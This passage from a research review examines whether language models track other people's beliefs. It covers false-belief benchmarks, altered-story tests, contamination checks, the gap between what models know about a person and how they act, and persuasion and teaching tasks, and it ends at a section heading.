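Strachan and colleagues tested this with stories that had three possible endings. In one story, Michael, who was awkward and wrote poetry at school, meets his former classmate Amanda at a reunion. In one ending, she insults the awkward poet from her English class, which suggests she hasn't recognized him. In another, she asks where the bar is, which gives no clue. In the third, she asks whether he still writes poetry, which suggests she has recognized him. People and GPT-4 shifted their answers in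 the expected direction across all three endings. LLaMA2-70B distinguished the insult from the neutral question, but not the neutral question from the one about poetry. It also answered that someone had said something offensive in every story, even when nobody had.

If one model scored higher on a belief test and another scored higher on an empathy rating, researchers would need to run a similar check. A cautious model and an effusive one could score differently on both measures even if they were equally able to work out what someone believes.

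The classic task may also not pose the same difficulty for a model as for a person. People have to set aside what they know about where the object is. Strachan and colleagues suggest that a model may have no viewpoint of its own to set aside, which would make it easier to track a character's belief. Kim and colleagues take the more practical approach of checking whether a model that has read the whole story wrongly attributes to a character information that the character lacks.

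### Beliefs about beliefs

Some tests ask what one person thinks another person believes. In the cat story, such a question would be "Where does Mark think John will look?" Each extra layer of belief raises the order of the question, but researchers count orders differently. In Hi-ToM, a 2023 benchmark with questions up to order four, a question about reality is order zero and a question about John's belief is order one. Street and colleagues count the test-taker's own mental state as the first layer, so for them a question about John's belief is order two.

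The MoToMQA benchmark tests theory of mind at orders two to six. It has seven stories of about 200 words, each with ten statements about mental states and ten factual statements of matching length. The factual statements show whether a wrong answer might come from complex grammar or a misread story. The researchers collected 29,259 responses from people in the UK, each of whom judged a single statement.

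| | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Order 6 | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 95 | 73 | 82 | 93 | 89 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 95 | 79 | 77 | 71 | 84 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54 | 52 | 57 | 59 | 41 | 52 |
| People | 96 | 93 | 82 | 98 | 82 | 90 |

The figures are percentages of mental-state statements answered correctly. Flan-PaLM is PaLM with extra training in following instructions. PaLM without that training scored 59% overall, so model size alone was not enough.

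The human scores are probably higher than a typical person's would be, which puts the models at a disadvantage in the comparison. Street and colleagues took the majority answer to each statement and marked that as right or wrong. If 60% of people got every statement right, the human score would be 100%.

Street and colleagues say that GPT-4 exceeded adult performance at the sixth order, but their own test found no significant difference. Each order has only 14 distinct statements, which they presented under four conditions, so the gap between GPT-4's 93% and the adults' 82% amounts to six answers out of 56.

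### Conversations that someone missed

A story can reveal what its characters know, for instance by mentioning that someone "did not see this". People rarely spell this out in conversation. FANToM therefore uses 256 conversations in which characters leave and come back, with about 10,000 questions in total. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee while her friends discuss Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. When asked what breed Kailey would think the dog is, a model should answer that she doesn't know.

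Unlike characters in the classic tasks, who hold a false belief, Kailey has no belief about the breed, so the model has to recognize a gap in her knowledge. The dog's owner in the vet clinic example was in the same position.

Kim and colleagues asked about the same gap in six ways. Two questions had models state Kailey's belief in their own words and choose it from two options. Two more had them list everyone who could answer a question about the breed, and say yes or no for each person. The last two gave models the information and asked who knew it, in the same list and yes-or-no formats. The wrong options share many words with the conversation, which penalizes a model that only matches text.

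The strictest score requires a model to answer every question about the same piece of information correctly. All 13 models scored significantly lower than the comparison group of graduate students, who answered 32 sets of questions. Fine-tuning one model on FANToM conversations raised it above human scores on some question types, but it still fell well short of them when it had to answer the whole set consistently. Training on one format can apparently raise a model's scores without teaching it to keep consistent track of who knows what.

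### Asking for the beliefs themselves

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a second generation of benchmarks, which cover more kinds of mental state and were designed to stay out of training data. *ToMBench* (2024) tests 31 abilities with eight types of task, and GPT-4 scored lower than people did.

Even a broad set of questions leaves most of what a model might track untested. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob leaves. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box, but it may also attribute to Bob the belief that Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob has no reason to believe this, and researchers would notice the error only if they asked about that belief.

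In one test, the model writes out the characters' beliefs. In the first stage, it reads one of 895 stories from ToMBench and lists the relevant facts, what each character believes, and what characters believe about one another. In the second stage, it labels beliefs in seven ways, including whether each is true, where it came from, and whether it is private, shared or public. The reference set contains 22,343 beliefs.

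The best score for listing beliefs was 61.6%, on a measure that penalizes both missing and invented beliefs. The best score for labelling was 86%. Models were less accurate when they had to assign facts from the story to particular characters, and they had trouble labelling who has access to what. This suggests that a model can follow the events of a story well and still lose track of who knows about them, though listing many beliefs also gives it many more chances to be wrong than answering a single question.

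Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote most of OmniToM's reference answers. The researchers annotated 21 stories by hand, used them to choose the best annotator among several models, and then had that model annotate the other 895. GPT-5 judged whether beliefs matched when the models were compared. A low score on OmniToM may therefore partly reflect disagreement with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about which beliefs in a story are worth listing.

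### Scores from newer models

GPT-4's results from 2023 and early 2024 are now old. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (November 2026), Sahin, Webb and Frankland assumed that models pass classic false-belief tasks and studied how. Their main model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, is small enough for researchers to examine its internal activity in detail.

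Researchers have also moved towards testing how models act. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 matched people in one game where players have to anticipate an opponent's choices and beat them in another.

Scores on these tests are hard to find for models released in 2026 because publication is slower than the pace of new models. The journal version of the MoToMQA study, for example, came out in January 2026, about two years after its last tests of GPT-4. Current models would very probably pass the classic stories, so new results would be most informative on FANToM's full question sets and OmniToM's first stage.

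### Beliefs and feelings in one score

*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 finding by Wang and colleagues that 75.5% of theory-of-mind measures focus only on beliefs. This was meant as a criticism, because theory of mind also includes desires, intentions and emotions. But a narrow measure is an advantage when comparing belief-tracking with empathy. Kosinski's tasks and FANToM are both narrow in this way, since their questions concern only what is true and who knows or believes what.

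The broader batteries are harder to use. The one by Strachan and colleagues has 62 items: seven standard false-belief items, 12 on irony, 15 on faux pas, 16 on hints and 12 Strange Stories. With a single pooled score, a model could fail every standard false-belief item and still get 89%. Strachan and colleagues avoided this by reporting each test separately.

Even a single faux pas item tests more than belief-tracking, because the test-taker has to recognize both that Jill would feel hurt and that Lisa didn't know the curtains were new. Under the original rules, a test-taker has to answer four questions correctly, including whether anyone said something they shouldn't have. Strachan and colleagues counted only the question about Lisa's knowledge, partly because some people refused to blame a speaker who had simply forgotten something. The scoring rule therefore determines whether the same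 answers measure general social understanding or belief-tracking. This distinction matters for GPT-4, which recognized the hurt feelings but wouldn't commit to an answer about what the speaker knew.

ToMBench also mixes false-belief stories with faux pas, hints, persuasion and Strange Stories. Street and colleagues didn't control whether the mental states in MoToMQA's statements were thoughts or feelings, and they list this as something to fix. Their stories include a death and an affair, where working out who knows what is closely tied to how people feel about it.

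OmniToM makes it easier to separate belief tracking from empathetic response quality because it labels what each belief is about, with emotion as one of eight options. Researchers could compare a model's accuracy on beliefs about where things are with its accuracy on beliefs about how someone feels. They can't do this with a single total from a mixed battery. If that total correlated with ratings of how caring a model's replies sound, the items about hurt feelings could account for the whole correlation.

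## Does a correct answer show that the model tracked the belief?

A correct answer alone does not show that the model tracked the belief. Most false-belief stories have only two plausible answers, and a model can reach the right one in other ways. The story may have been in its training data. Word associations may also favour the right answer. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are more common there. A model could also have learned a rule from the many Sally-Anne stories online, such as "answer with the place where the object started".

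These explanations predict different patterns of errors:

| What produces the answer | New false-belief story | True-belief control | Change of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memorised story | Scores drop | Wrong if it resembles the memorised story | Scores drop |
| Word statistics | Right if the words happen to favour the answer | Same answer as in the false-belief version if the words are similar | Answers shift |
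| The rule "where the object started" | Right | Wrong | No effect |
| Tracking the belief | Right | Right | Little effect |

A model may do several of these things at once, so researchers usually have to ask how much of a score each one explains.

### Memorised stories

Developers train models on web text that includes published psychology tests. If the training data contains the test items, which researchers call contamination, a high score may just reflect recall. Keller and Eisenmann note that critics have raised this objection to GPT-4's results in the battery by Strachan and colleagues. But the models also correctly answered nearly all of the new false-belief items that Strachan and colleagues wrote to rule this out. Recall of particular stories can't explain that result, although familiarity with the general plot could.

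Outsiders can only check properly for contamination when a developer publishes its training data, as the OLMo developers do. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, looked for 192 false-belief passages in the data behind OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. A word-for-word search of the chat examples from the later stages of training found no matches. The web data was too large to search this way, so they checked its saved copies of the archive pages that host the passages. Those copies didn't contain the passages. The test was therefore almost certainly not in the training data, but the models could still have learned its plot from other Sally-Anne stories.

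### The transparent bag

In Kosinski's popcorn story, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as what Sam believes is in the bag. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed only the bag's material, to transparent plastic, so that Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability.

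Other changes had just as little effect. GPT-3.5 assigned "chocolate" a probability of 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend she believed had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the story where Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box, Ullman asked where *Mark* thinks the cat is. GPT-3.5 gave the basket 99%, although Mark had taken the cat out of it. A model that had learned to answer these questions with the wrong location would make this error.

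Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine answers a hundred problems like 3 × 7 correctly and then completely fails at 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply, even though it is over 99% accurate.

However, results from single prompts can be unstable. Ullman also had GPT-3.5 complete a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating. With the transparent bag, the model favoured "popcorn", the right answer, by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported a failure here too, because an accidental double space in the prompt made "chocolate" the more likely word.

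The best-known reply to Ullman is that people also fail some of these items. Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories to 757 people, who failed half of the alterations. Hu and colleagues add that the models still did significantly worse than people. They also point out that the altered stories test more than belief-tracking, since the reader must combine the character's view with physical facts such as transparency.

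Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find the step GPT-4 was missing. They took 14 stories with transparent containers, added a different hint each time, and ran each version 20 times.

| Hint added to the story | GPT-4 (% right) |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20 |
| She looks at the container | 40 |
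| She looks and recognizes what the label says | 27 |
| She looks and visualizes what is inside | 56 |
| She looks and recognizes what is inside | 90 |

GPT-4 abandoned the label once the story said that the character recognized the contents, so it wasn't rigidly repeating it. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match patterns but fails to make inferences that people make automatically. Keller and Eisenmann attribute many of the errors to a limited grasp of the physical world, since a language model has never seen a transparent bag. This explanation fits poorly with the second row, where saying that anyone could see inside made no difference. The big improvement came from stating what the character knew. Working out what someone knows from what she can see is a large part of belief-tracking, so the 90% score comes from a task that leaves much of it out.

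GPT-4's error is to treat someone who knows a fact as if she didn't, which is the reverse of the error in the vet clinic's condolence. A chatbot with this fault might tell the dog's owner to wait for the vet's explanation when she has already read the diagnosis.

These are old models, and newer ones may well pass, but that would be weak evidence because Ullman's stories have been public since early 2023. He declined to supply a systematic benchmark partly because developers could train on it. Hu and colleagues call it "training away" when a developer corrects a model's published failures without changing how it reasons. They recommend testing open models, which stay fixed after release.

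### Tests built to make models fail

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) looked for shortcuts in how 15 models answered six sets of questions about social situations. The title refers to a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading cues from his questioner. They compared each model with a baseline that always gives the most common answer in the set. If 70% of the right answers are "no", for example, a model could score 70% by always answering "no", without understanding any of the questions. On several sets, the best model did about as well as this baseline, and on faux pas stories it did worse.

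One of the six sets combined Kosinski's false-belief stories with true-belief controls and Ullman's alterations, for a total of 183 questions. Accuracy fell on the altered stories, and Shapira and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were using shallow shortcuts. The missing inference that Pi and colleagues later identified could explain some of these errors. Accuracy also depended on the prompt. On a set of general social questions, GPT-4 scored 79% when it chose an answer directly and 72% when it had to reason step by step first.

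Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, automated the search for failures. Their program, ExploreToM, builds stories from simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone something in private. The researchers wrote rules for how each action changes the world and each character's knowledge, so the program can work out the right answers without a language model. It can also add a secret onlooker or make someone in the room too distracted to notice an event.

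ExploreToM then looks for stories that a particular model gets wrong. It uses a standard search method called A\*, which here gives each unfinished story *s* a score:

$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s)$$

The term *g* is the model's accuracy on questions about the story so far. The term *h* estimates how unlikely the finished story is to meet the researcher's requirements, such as a certain number of characters. The program favours stories with low scores, so it keeps extending the ones whose questions the model already tends to answer badly.

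Across 18 types of story, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 9% to 77%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 0% to 75%. The lowest figures are widely quoted, but none of these figures estimates how often the models would be wrong about an ordinary story, because the program selected the stories for each model by looking for its errors. The results do show that a model with perfect scores on the classic task can fail badly on stories made from similar events. Sclar and colleagues also found that models had trouble keeping track of plain facts, such as where an object was, so not every failure is a failure to track beliefs.

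### Two studies with balanced passages

To estimate how much a model's answers depend on what a character knows, researchers need to choose test items in advance and balance them to limit shortcuts. Two 2026 studies used the same 192 passages from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), which found that GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people.

The passages are 12 stories in 16 versions each. The versions vary whether the character sees someone move the object, which location is mentioned first, and which is mentioned last. They also vary the final sentence, which says either that the character "thinks" the object is somewhere or that she goes to get it. A model that always names the original location, or always names the last one mentioned, gets exactly half of the passages right.

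Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models from five families. For each passage, they compared the probabilities of the two locations:

$$\text{log odds} = \log P(\text{original location}) - \log P(\text{new location})$$

They then tested whether this number was higher when the character had missed the move. A model that always favours one location can still pass this test if it favours that location less when the character's knowledge points to the other location. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a reliable shift in 14 of the 41 models, all in the right direction.

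The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), got only 74.5% right, compared with 82.7% for people. The average model got 56.4%. Each tenfold increase in size added about eight percentage points, while the amount of training text and instruction tuning (fine-tuning to follow requests) made no reliable difference. The researchers also tested seven larger models, most of them with about 70 billion parameters. All seven showed the shift, but the best scored only 73.4%.

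The "language statistics" in the title refers to an argument about people, which *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* also sets out. If a model's probabilities fully explained how people answer, people could in principle have learned the task from language alone. But what the character had seen still affected people's answers after the analysis accounted for each model's probabilities, so no model fully explained them. This result doesn't show that the models rely on shallow word associations. Tracking beliefs would help a model predict the next word in many stories, so a model could also learn to do it from text.

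Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models and analysed each condition separately. Larger models did better when the character had missed the move but worse when she had seen it. Accuracy also depended heavily on the final sentence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from OLMo 2 at the end of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

| Parameters | "Goes to get": missed move | "Goes to get": saw move | Shift | "Thinks": missed move | "Thinks": saw move | Shift |
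|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 77 | 2 | 29 | 75 | 4 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 100 | 4 | 56 | 69 | 25 |
| 13 billion | 54 | 90 | 44 | 94 | 19 | 13 |
| 32 billion | 83 | 75 | 58 | 98 | 35 | 33 |

The shift is how much more often, in percentage points, the model names the original location when the character missed the move than when she saw it. It equals the sum of the two scores minus 100. If the model's answers don't depend on what the character saw, the shift is zero, whichever location the model names more often.

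When the passage ends in "thinks", the 13-billion model names the original location in 94% of the passages where the character missed the move and 81% of those where she saw it, which is close to the simple rule. A researcher who used only false-belief stories ending in "thinks" would score this model at 94%. When the passage ends in "goes to get", the 7-billion model nearly always names the object's real location.

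The shifts also help reconcile the two studies by showing how larger models can respond more to what the character knows, as Trott and colleagues found, and yet do worse on true beliefs. In OLMo 2, the larger models favour the original location more strongly, which lowers their scores on true beliefs, but they also change their answers more depending on what the character saw. People's 82.7% corresponds to a shift of about 65 points. The largest OLMo 2 model comes close to that shift with "goes to get" but falls well short with "thinks".

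"Thinks" probably has this effect because it hints that the belief is false. "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" is a natural thing to say if Bo may not have gone, but a speaker who knows that Bo went would more naturally say "Alex knows." "Thinks" also made people more likely to answer with the original location, by about as much as it did for the average model. But what the character saw had a larger effect on people than on any of the 41 models.

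Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tracked OLMo 2 through its training. It did well on a grammar test almost immediately but needed about an eighth of its training text to beat chance on the belief passages. The effect of "thinks" appeared during pre-training, so later chat training didn't create it. Across all the model families, instruction-tuned versions were somewhat more accurate than the originals and less affected by the wording. Versions with extra training in step-by-step reasoning were also more accurate overall, but more affected by the wording. This last result comes from only two families, and the scoring method compared answer probabilities directly, so these models had no chance to reason first.

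None of the models in these two studies is close to the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. But the results are a good reason to distrust belief scores from any test that lacks true-belief controls and varied wording.

### Does the model have a theory?

If theory of mind is really a theory, it should be one set of principles about how beliefs and desires cause actions, and those principles should work for both prediction and explanation. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether GPT-4o's answers could all come from one causal model, even if that model differs from the human one.

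In their first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason's beliefs about the contents may be wrong, and he likes or dislikes each fruit. The researchers asked GPT-4o which container he would open for all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and contents. Its answers matched a rule-based model of human reasoning better than versions of that model that left out beliefs, desires or the effort of walking. The test was easy, since always answering "the nearby box" would have been right 85% of the time, but GPT-4o also got some of the exceptions right.

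They then moved the problem to a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Action and romance films replace apples and oranges, and waiting replaces walking. If GPT-4o were applying the same principles, its answers in one setting should predict its answers in the other. Its predicted actions correlated at only 0.48 across the two settings. The researchers also had GPT-4o infer the character's beliefs and desires from an action. The inferred beliefs correlated at 0.78 across the settings, but the inferred desires correlated at only 0.18.

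A further test looked for consistency within each setting. By Bayes' rule, a model's predictions of actions also determine what it should infer from an action:

$$P(\text{mental state} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{mental state}) \times P(\text{mental state})$$

The beliefs and desires GPT-4o inferred didn't match the ones its own predictions implied. It also fell short on a more lenient check, which only required that the beliefs and desires it inferred would lead it to predict the action it had just explained. For example, if a model explains that Jason crossed the room because he believed the box held only oranges, which he dislikes, it should also predict that Jason would cross the room if he held that belief.

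Muchovej and colleagues argue that their criterion is more charitable than the usual benchmarks because it doesn't require human-like answers. Their practical reason for it is that a model with a single coherent theory would be more trustworthy in unfamiliar situations. Both points are reasonable, but the comparison between the two settings has a flaw. If Jason dislikes oranges, he can still take an apple from a box that holds both fruits, so he has no reason to walk past it. But someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of an action-romance, and might sensibly wait for a pure action film. A disliked genre and a mixed film occur together in 10 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires. An 85-minute wait may also put people off more than a 50-step walk. A coherent theory could therefore give different answers in the two settings, especially about desires, where GPT-4o's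 correlation was lowest.

The consistency test is stronger evidence because it stays within one setting and so avoids this problem. But its standard is a nearly perfect score, and it compares the model with a rule-based model instead of people, who might not be perfectly consistent either. The study covers only one language model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The result for belief-tracking is less negative than the paper's title suggests, because inferences about beliefs carried over between the settings far better than anything else did.

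### Same answers or same computation

Some of these disputes depend on a distinction that Hu and colleagues draw between giving the answers people give and reaching them by the same kind of computation. They also identify a more specific claim, that the model does this by running a theory of how mental states cause actions in reverse, to infer mental states from actions. Each claim includes the one before it, so evidence that a model gives the same answers as people is only weak support for the claim that it uses such a theory.

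Most of the dispute between Kosinski and Ullman can be resolved by separating the claim that a model passes the tests from the claim that it has theory of mind. Kosinski argued that if models pass the standard tests, either they have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it in people either. Hu and colleagues respond with an example based on the mirror test, in which a child or animal sees a red mark on its own forehead in a mirror and reaches up to touch it. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass, but nobody would conclude that the robot recognizes itself or that the test is worthless for children. Similarly, GPT-4 can match six-year-olds on standard stories, as Kosinski found, and still reach its answers differently, as the altered stories suggest.

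Other disagreements remain, such as whether models do worse than people on transparent bags. That question is only about answers, and settling it requires data from both models and people. The gap between 74.5% and 82.7% on the balanced passages is also a difference in behaviour, whatever its cause. A wrong answer can be as misleading about the computation as a right one, because a model may track the belief correctly and still fail by misreading a physical detail or giving too much weight to a word like "confusingly".

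Hu and colleagues think research should focus on whether models compute as people do. A chatbot talking to the dog's owner could use a method no human uses, as long as it responds to what she has and hasn't heard, whether or not anyone uses the word "thinks". But the method matters when comparing belief-tracking with empathetic response quality. If a model's belief score mostly reflects a habit of naming the original location, and we find that the score is unrelated to how caring the model's replies sound, we would learn only about that habit, not about belief-tracking.

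## Do models use what they know about a person's beliefs when they act?

Models often don't act on what they know about a person's beliefs. A model can correctly answer that a person hasn't heard some piece of news and then predict or choose actions as if the person had. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this the "knowing-doing gap". The gap is smaller in some newer models and in models that write out their reasoning first, and the best model on one test no longer shows it. The chatbot's condolence would have hurt the dog's owner just as much even if the chatbot could have answered, when asked, that she hadn't heard the diagnosis.

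### From what someone knows to what they will do

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, measured the gap with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't mention what Mary can see, so the model has to use the fact that nobody can see into a closed can. It then gets three questions:

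1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mold? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mold? (Pay.)
3. Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The right answers to questions 2 and 3 both depend on Mary not knowing about the mold. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. These are the results for six of the 21 models (percentages correct):

| | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
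|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Llama-3.1-405B's score of 10% is too low to come from guessing. The model almost always judged people by facts they had no way of knowing. The vet clinic's condolence contained the same mistake.

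Reasoning step by step doesn't always help, because the reasoning can leave out the crucial fact. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbor sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbor would keep away and call animal control. When Gu and colleagues prompted it to think step by step, it wrote several sentences about the danger of snakebite, didn't mention that the neighbor couldn't see the snake, and gave the same answer.

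When the researchers put a model's own answer about awareness back into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on predicting behavior and from 25% to 84% on judging it. GPT-4o also improved, but reached only 42% on judgments. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could evidently work out what follows from Mary's ignorance, but it usually didn't do so unless the prompt reminded it that she was unaware.

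The near-perfect scores on the awareness question may overstate the models' ability, though. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answers "no" would score 100%, and there are no true-belief controls to detect this. The judgment question is also slightly ambiguous, since a model could take it to mean "is it a good idea to buy moldy chips?" The behavior question doesn't have that ambiguity, and GPT-5 still got it wrong more than a third of the time.

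### Predicting people and adapting to them

Even in the behavior question, the model only observes Mary. *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes this as typical, citing a survey of 21 papers in which 12 made the model a passive observer and only three made it an active participant.

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, adapting one's own behavior to them. Testers can usually assume that a person who makes a good prediction will also use it. Riemer and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for language models, and that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are therefore "broken".

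Their main evidence comes from Rock, Paper, Scissors. A model plays 100 rounds against an opponent who always makes the same move. The researchers measure its regret, which is how much worse it does than the best possible player:

$$\text{regret per round} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*}-r_t\right)$$

Here T is the number of rounds, $r_t$ is the model's reward in round t (1 for a win, 0 for a tie, −1 for a loss), and $r_t^{*}$ is the best player's reward. A model that always wins has a regret of 0, and one that picks moves at random has a regret of about 1.

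Llama-2-70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had played the winning response to each prediction, its regret would have been about 0.05. Its actual regret was 0.97, which is no better than playing at random.

Riemer and colleagues consider the objection that random play is sensible because no opponent can exploit it. They reply that random play protects against the worst possible opponent without adapting to the actual one. Their reply seems right for a chatbot, which is usually trying to help the person it is talking to.

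A stronger objection is that the experiment has little to do with other minds. The opponent has no changing beliefs to track, and continuing a long run of "Rock" is ordinary text prediction. When the researchers posed the prediction as a question, the accuracy of another model, Mixtral, fell from 96.7% to 59.6%, and with step-by-step reasoning it fell to 33.5%, which is chance. Even when told the opponent's next move, Llama-3-70B had a regret of 0.24, compared with 0.08 for a simple learning program that had to discover the pattern itself. A model that is told Rock is coming and still doesn't reliably choose Paper has trouble using information in general, not just information about people.

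This objection doesn't vindicate the benchmarks, because models that predicted well still didn't always adapt their behavior well. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs showed the reverse pattern, with a regret of only 0.07 even though it predicted just 63.7% of the opponent's moves. It played better than Llama-2-70B but predicted worse, which a single shared ability can't explain. However, its prediction score may be low simply because training a model to reason makes it worse at continuing patterns in text.

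### Making someone believe something

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally-Anne test by giving the model the goal of making Sally hold a particular belief, rather than asking where she will look. The model can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, and the characters believe what they have witnessed. To make Sally wrongly believe that the ball is in the basket, the model has to let her see it there, send her out, and then move the ball. Harder goals involve several beliefs at once or beliefs about beliefs.

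For each goal, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal comes true, with questions about who believes what. A model's answers to these questions can be compared directly with its actions. The percentages below are for the 440 tasks that involve false beliefs.

| | Answered every question correctly | Achieved the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 48 |
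| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | 77 | 80 |

GPT-5 showed no gap and was the only model to outperform the 40 human participants. In 74 tasks, it achieved the goal but got at least one of the matching questions wrong. A wrong answer about beliefs is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 can't act on them.

The other three models had large gaps, but the difficulty of planning could explain much of them. To achieve a goal, a model has to get a sequence of moves right and satisfy every part of the goal at once, whereas it can answer the questions one at a time.

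In *Do large language models have a planning theory of mind?*, Moore and colleagues (2025) had models try to change someone's beliefs by choosing which facts to present in a chat. This is closer to what chatbots normally do, but Slater and colleagues note that the task has no matching set of questions. If a model fails to persuade someone, it is hard to know whether it misjudged their beliefs or judged them correctly but chose the wrong facts.

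### Telling, asking or staying quiet

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models on a game that needs much less planning. The model reads about people entering and leaving a room and moving objects between containers. It is then told which player will have to say what is in one of the containers. A right answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model can pass with no deduction, or it can tell a player what is in a container or ask a player about one, either of which deducts half a point. Telling a teammate is worthwhile only if the teammate would otherwise answer wrong.

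When models had to act without reasoning first, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. In scenarios where a teammate had left the room and might have an outdated belief, seven of the more capable models chose the right action 64.3% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. But when Ackerman asked six of those seven what a mistaken teammate believed, they were right 99.7% of the time.

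The models' typical mistake was to spend half a point telling a teammate something the teammate already believed, rather than to recognize a false belief and leave it uncorrected. A crude rule, "tell anyone who has left the room", would produce much the same pattern. It would score 50% on these scenarios but 100% on another set, in which the teammate has either left and missed a change or is still in the room. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60% and 98.3% on the two sets, close to the rule's scores. GPT-5.2-chat scored 98.3% on both, so it must have used a better method.

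Ackerman also replaced the story with a plain list of what each player knew or believed. The average score on the harder set rose from 64.3% to 97.4%. The capable models could choose the right action once the beliefs were listed, which fits the effect of reminders in SimpleToM. The best models that reasoned before acting were nearly perfect even without the list.

Models had more trouble recognizing their own ignorance. In some scenarios, the model's character leaves while others stay behind, and the model will later have to name a container's contents. It should ask a teammate, because someone could have moved the object. No model that acted without reasoning first did much better than chance, and several scored exactly 50%, the score a model would get by always passing. Asking these models directly whether they knew the contents for certain raised accuracy to only 61.5%, so their main problem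 was failing to recognize that they didn't know, rather than failing to act on it. Some models matched the ten human participants when they reasoned before acting.

A similar failure in a conversation with someone in distress would be replying without first asking what they know. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that models rarely ask such questions in supportive replies, though nobody has shown that the two problems share a cause.

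### Evidence that models do act on what others don't know

*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap. In its task, a learner travels down a map of connected points, collecting rewards, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the whole map and the learner's route, and can reveal one connection. If the learner passed up a large reward within reach, they probably didn't know how to get to it.

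An ideal teacher would give each connection x the value

$$U(x)=\sum_{K}P(K\mid \text{route})\,\bigl[V(K+x)-V(K)\bigr]$$

where K is a set of connections that the learner might know and V(K) is the most reward they could collect by using it. In words, the teacher works out what the learner is likely to know, then reveals whatever would help them most. A lazier teacher could ignore the learner and reveal the connection between the two most valuable points.

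Most models' choices fit the ideal teacher best, even though no prompt included a question about what the learner knew. Some human teachers relied more on the lazy rule. The models' results don't show how they computed their choices, but they count against the view that models use such inferences only when asked.

In a second experiment, the researchers first had models mark three connections that the learner probably didn't know. The models marked sensible ones, but their later teaching didn't reliably improve, and some got worse. The same exercise helps people. It may not have helped most models because they already took the learner's ignorance into account, though that wouldn't explain why some got worse.

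### Coordinating without talking

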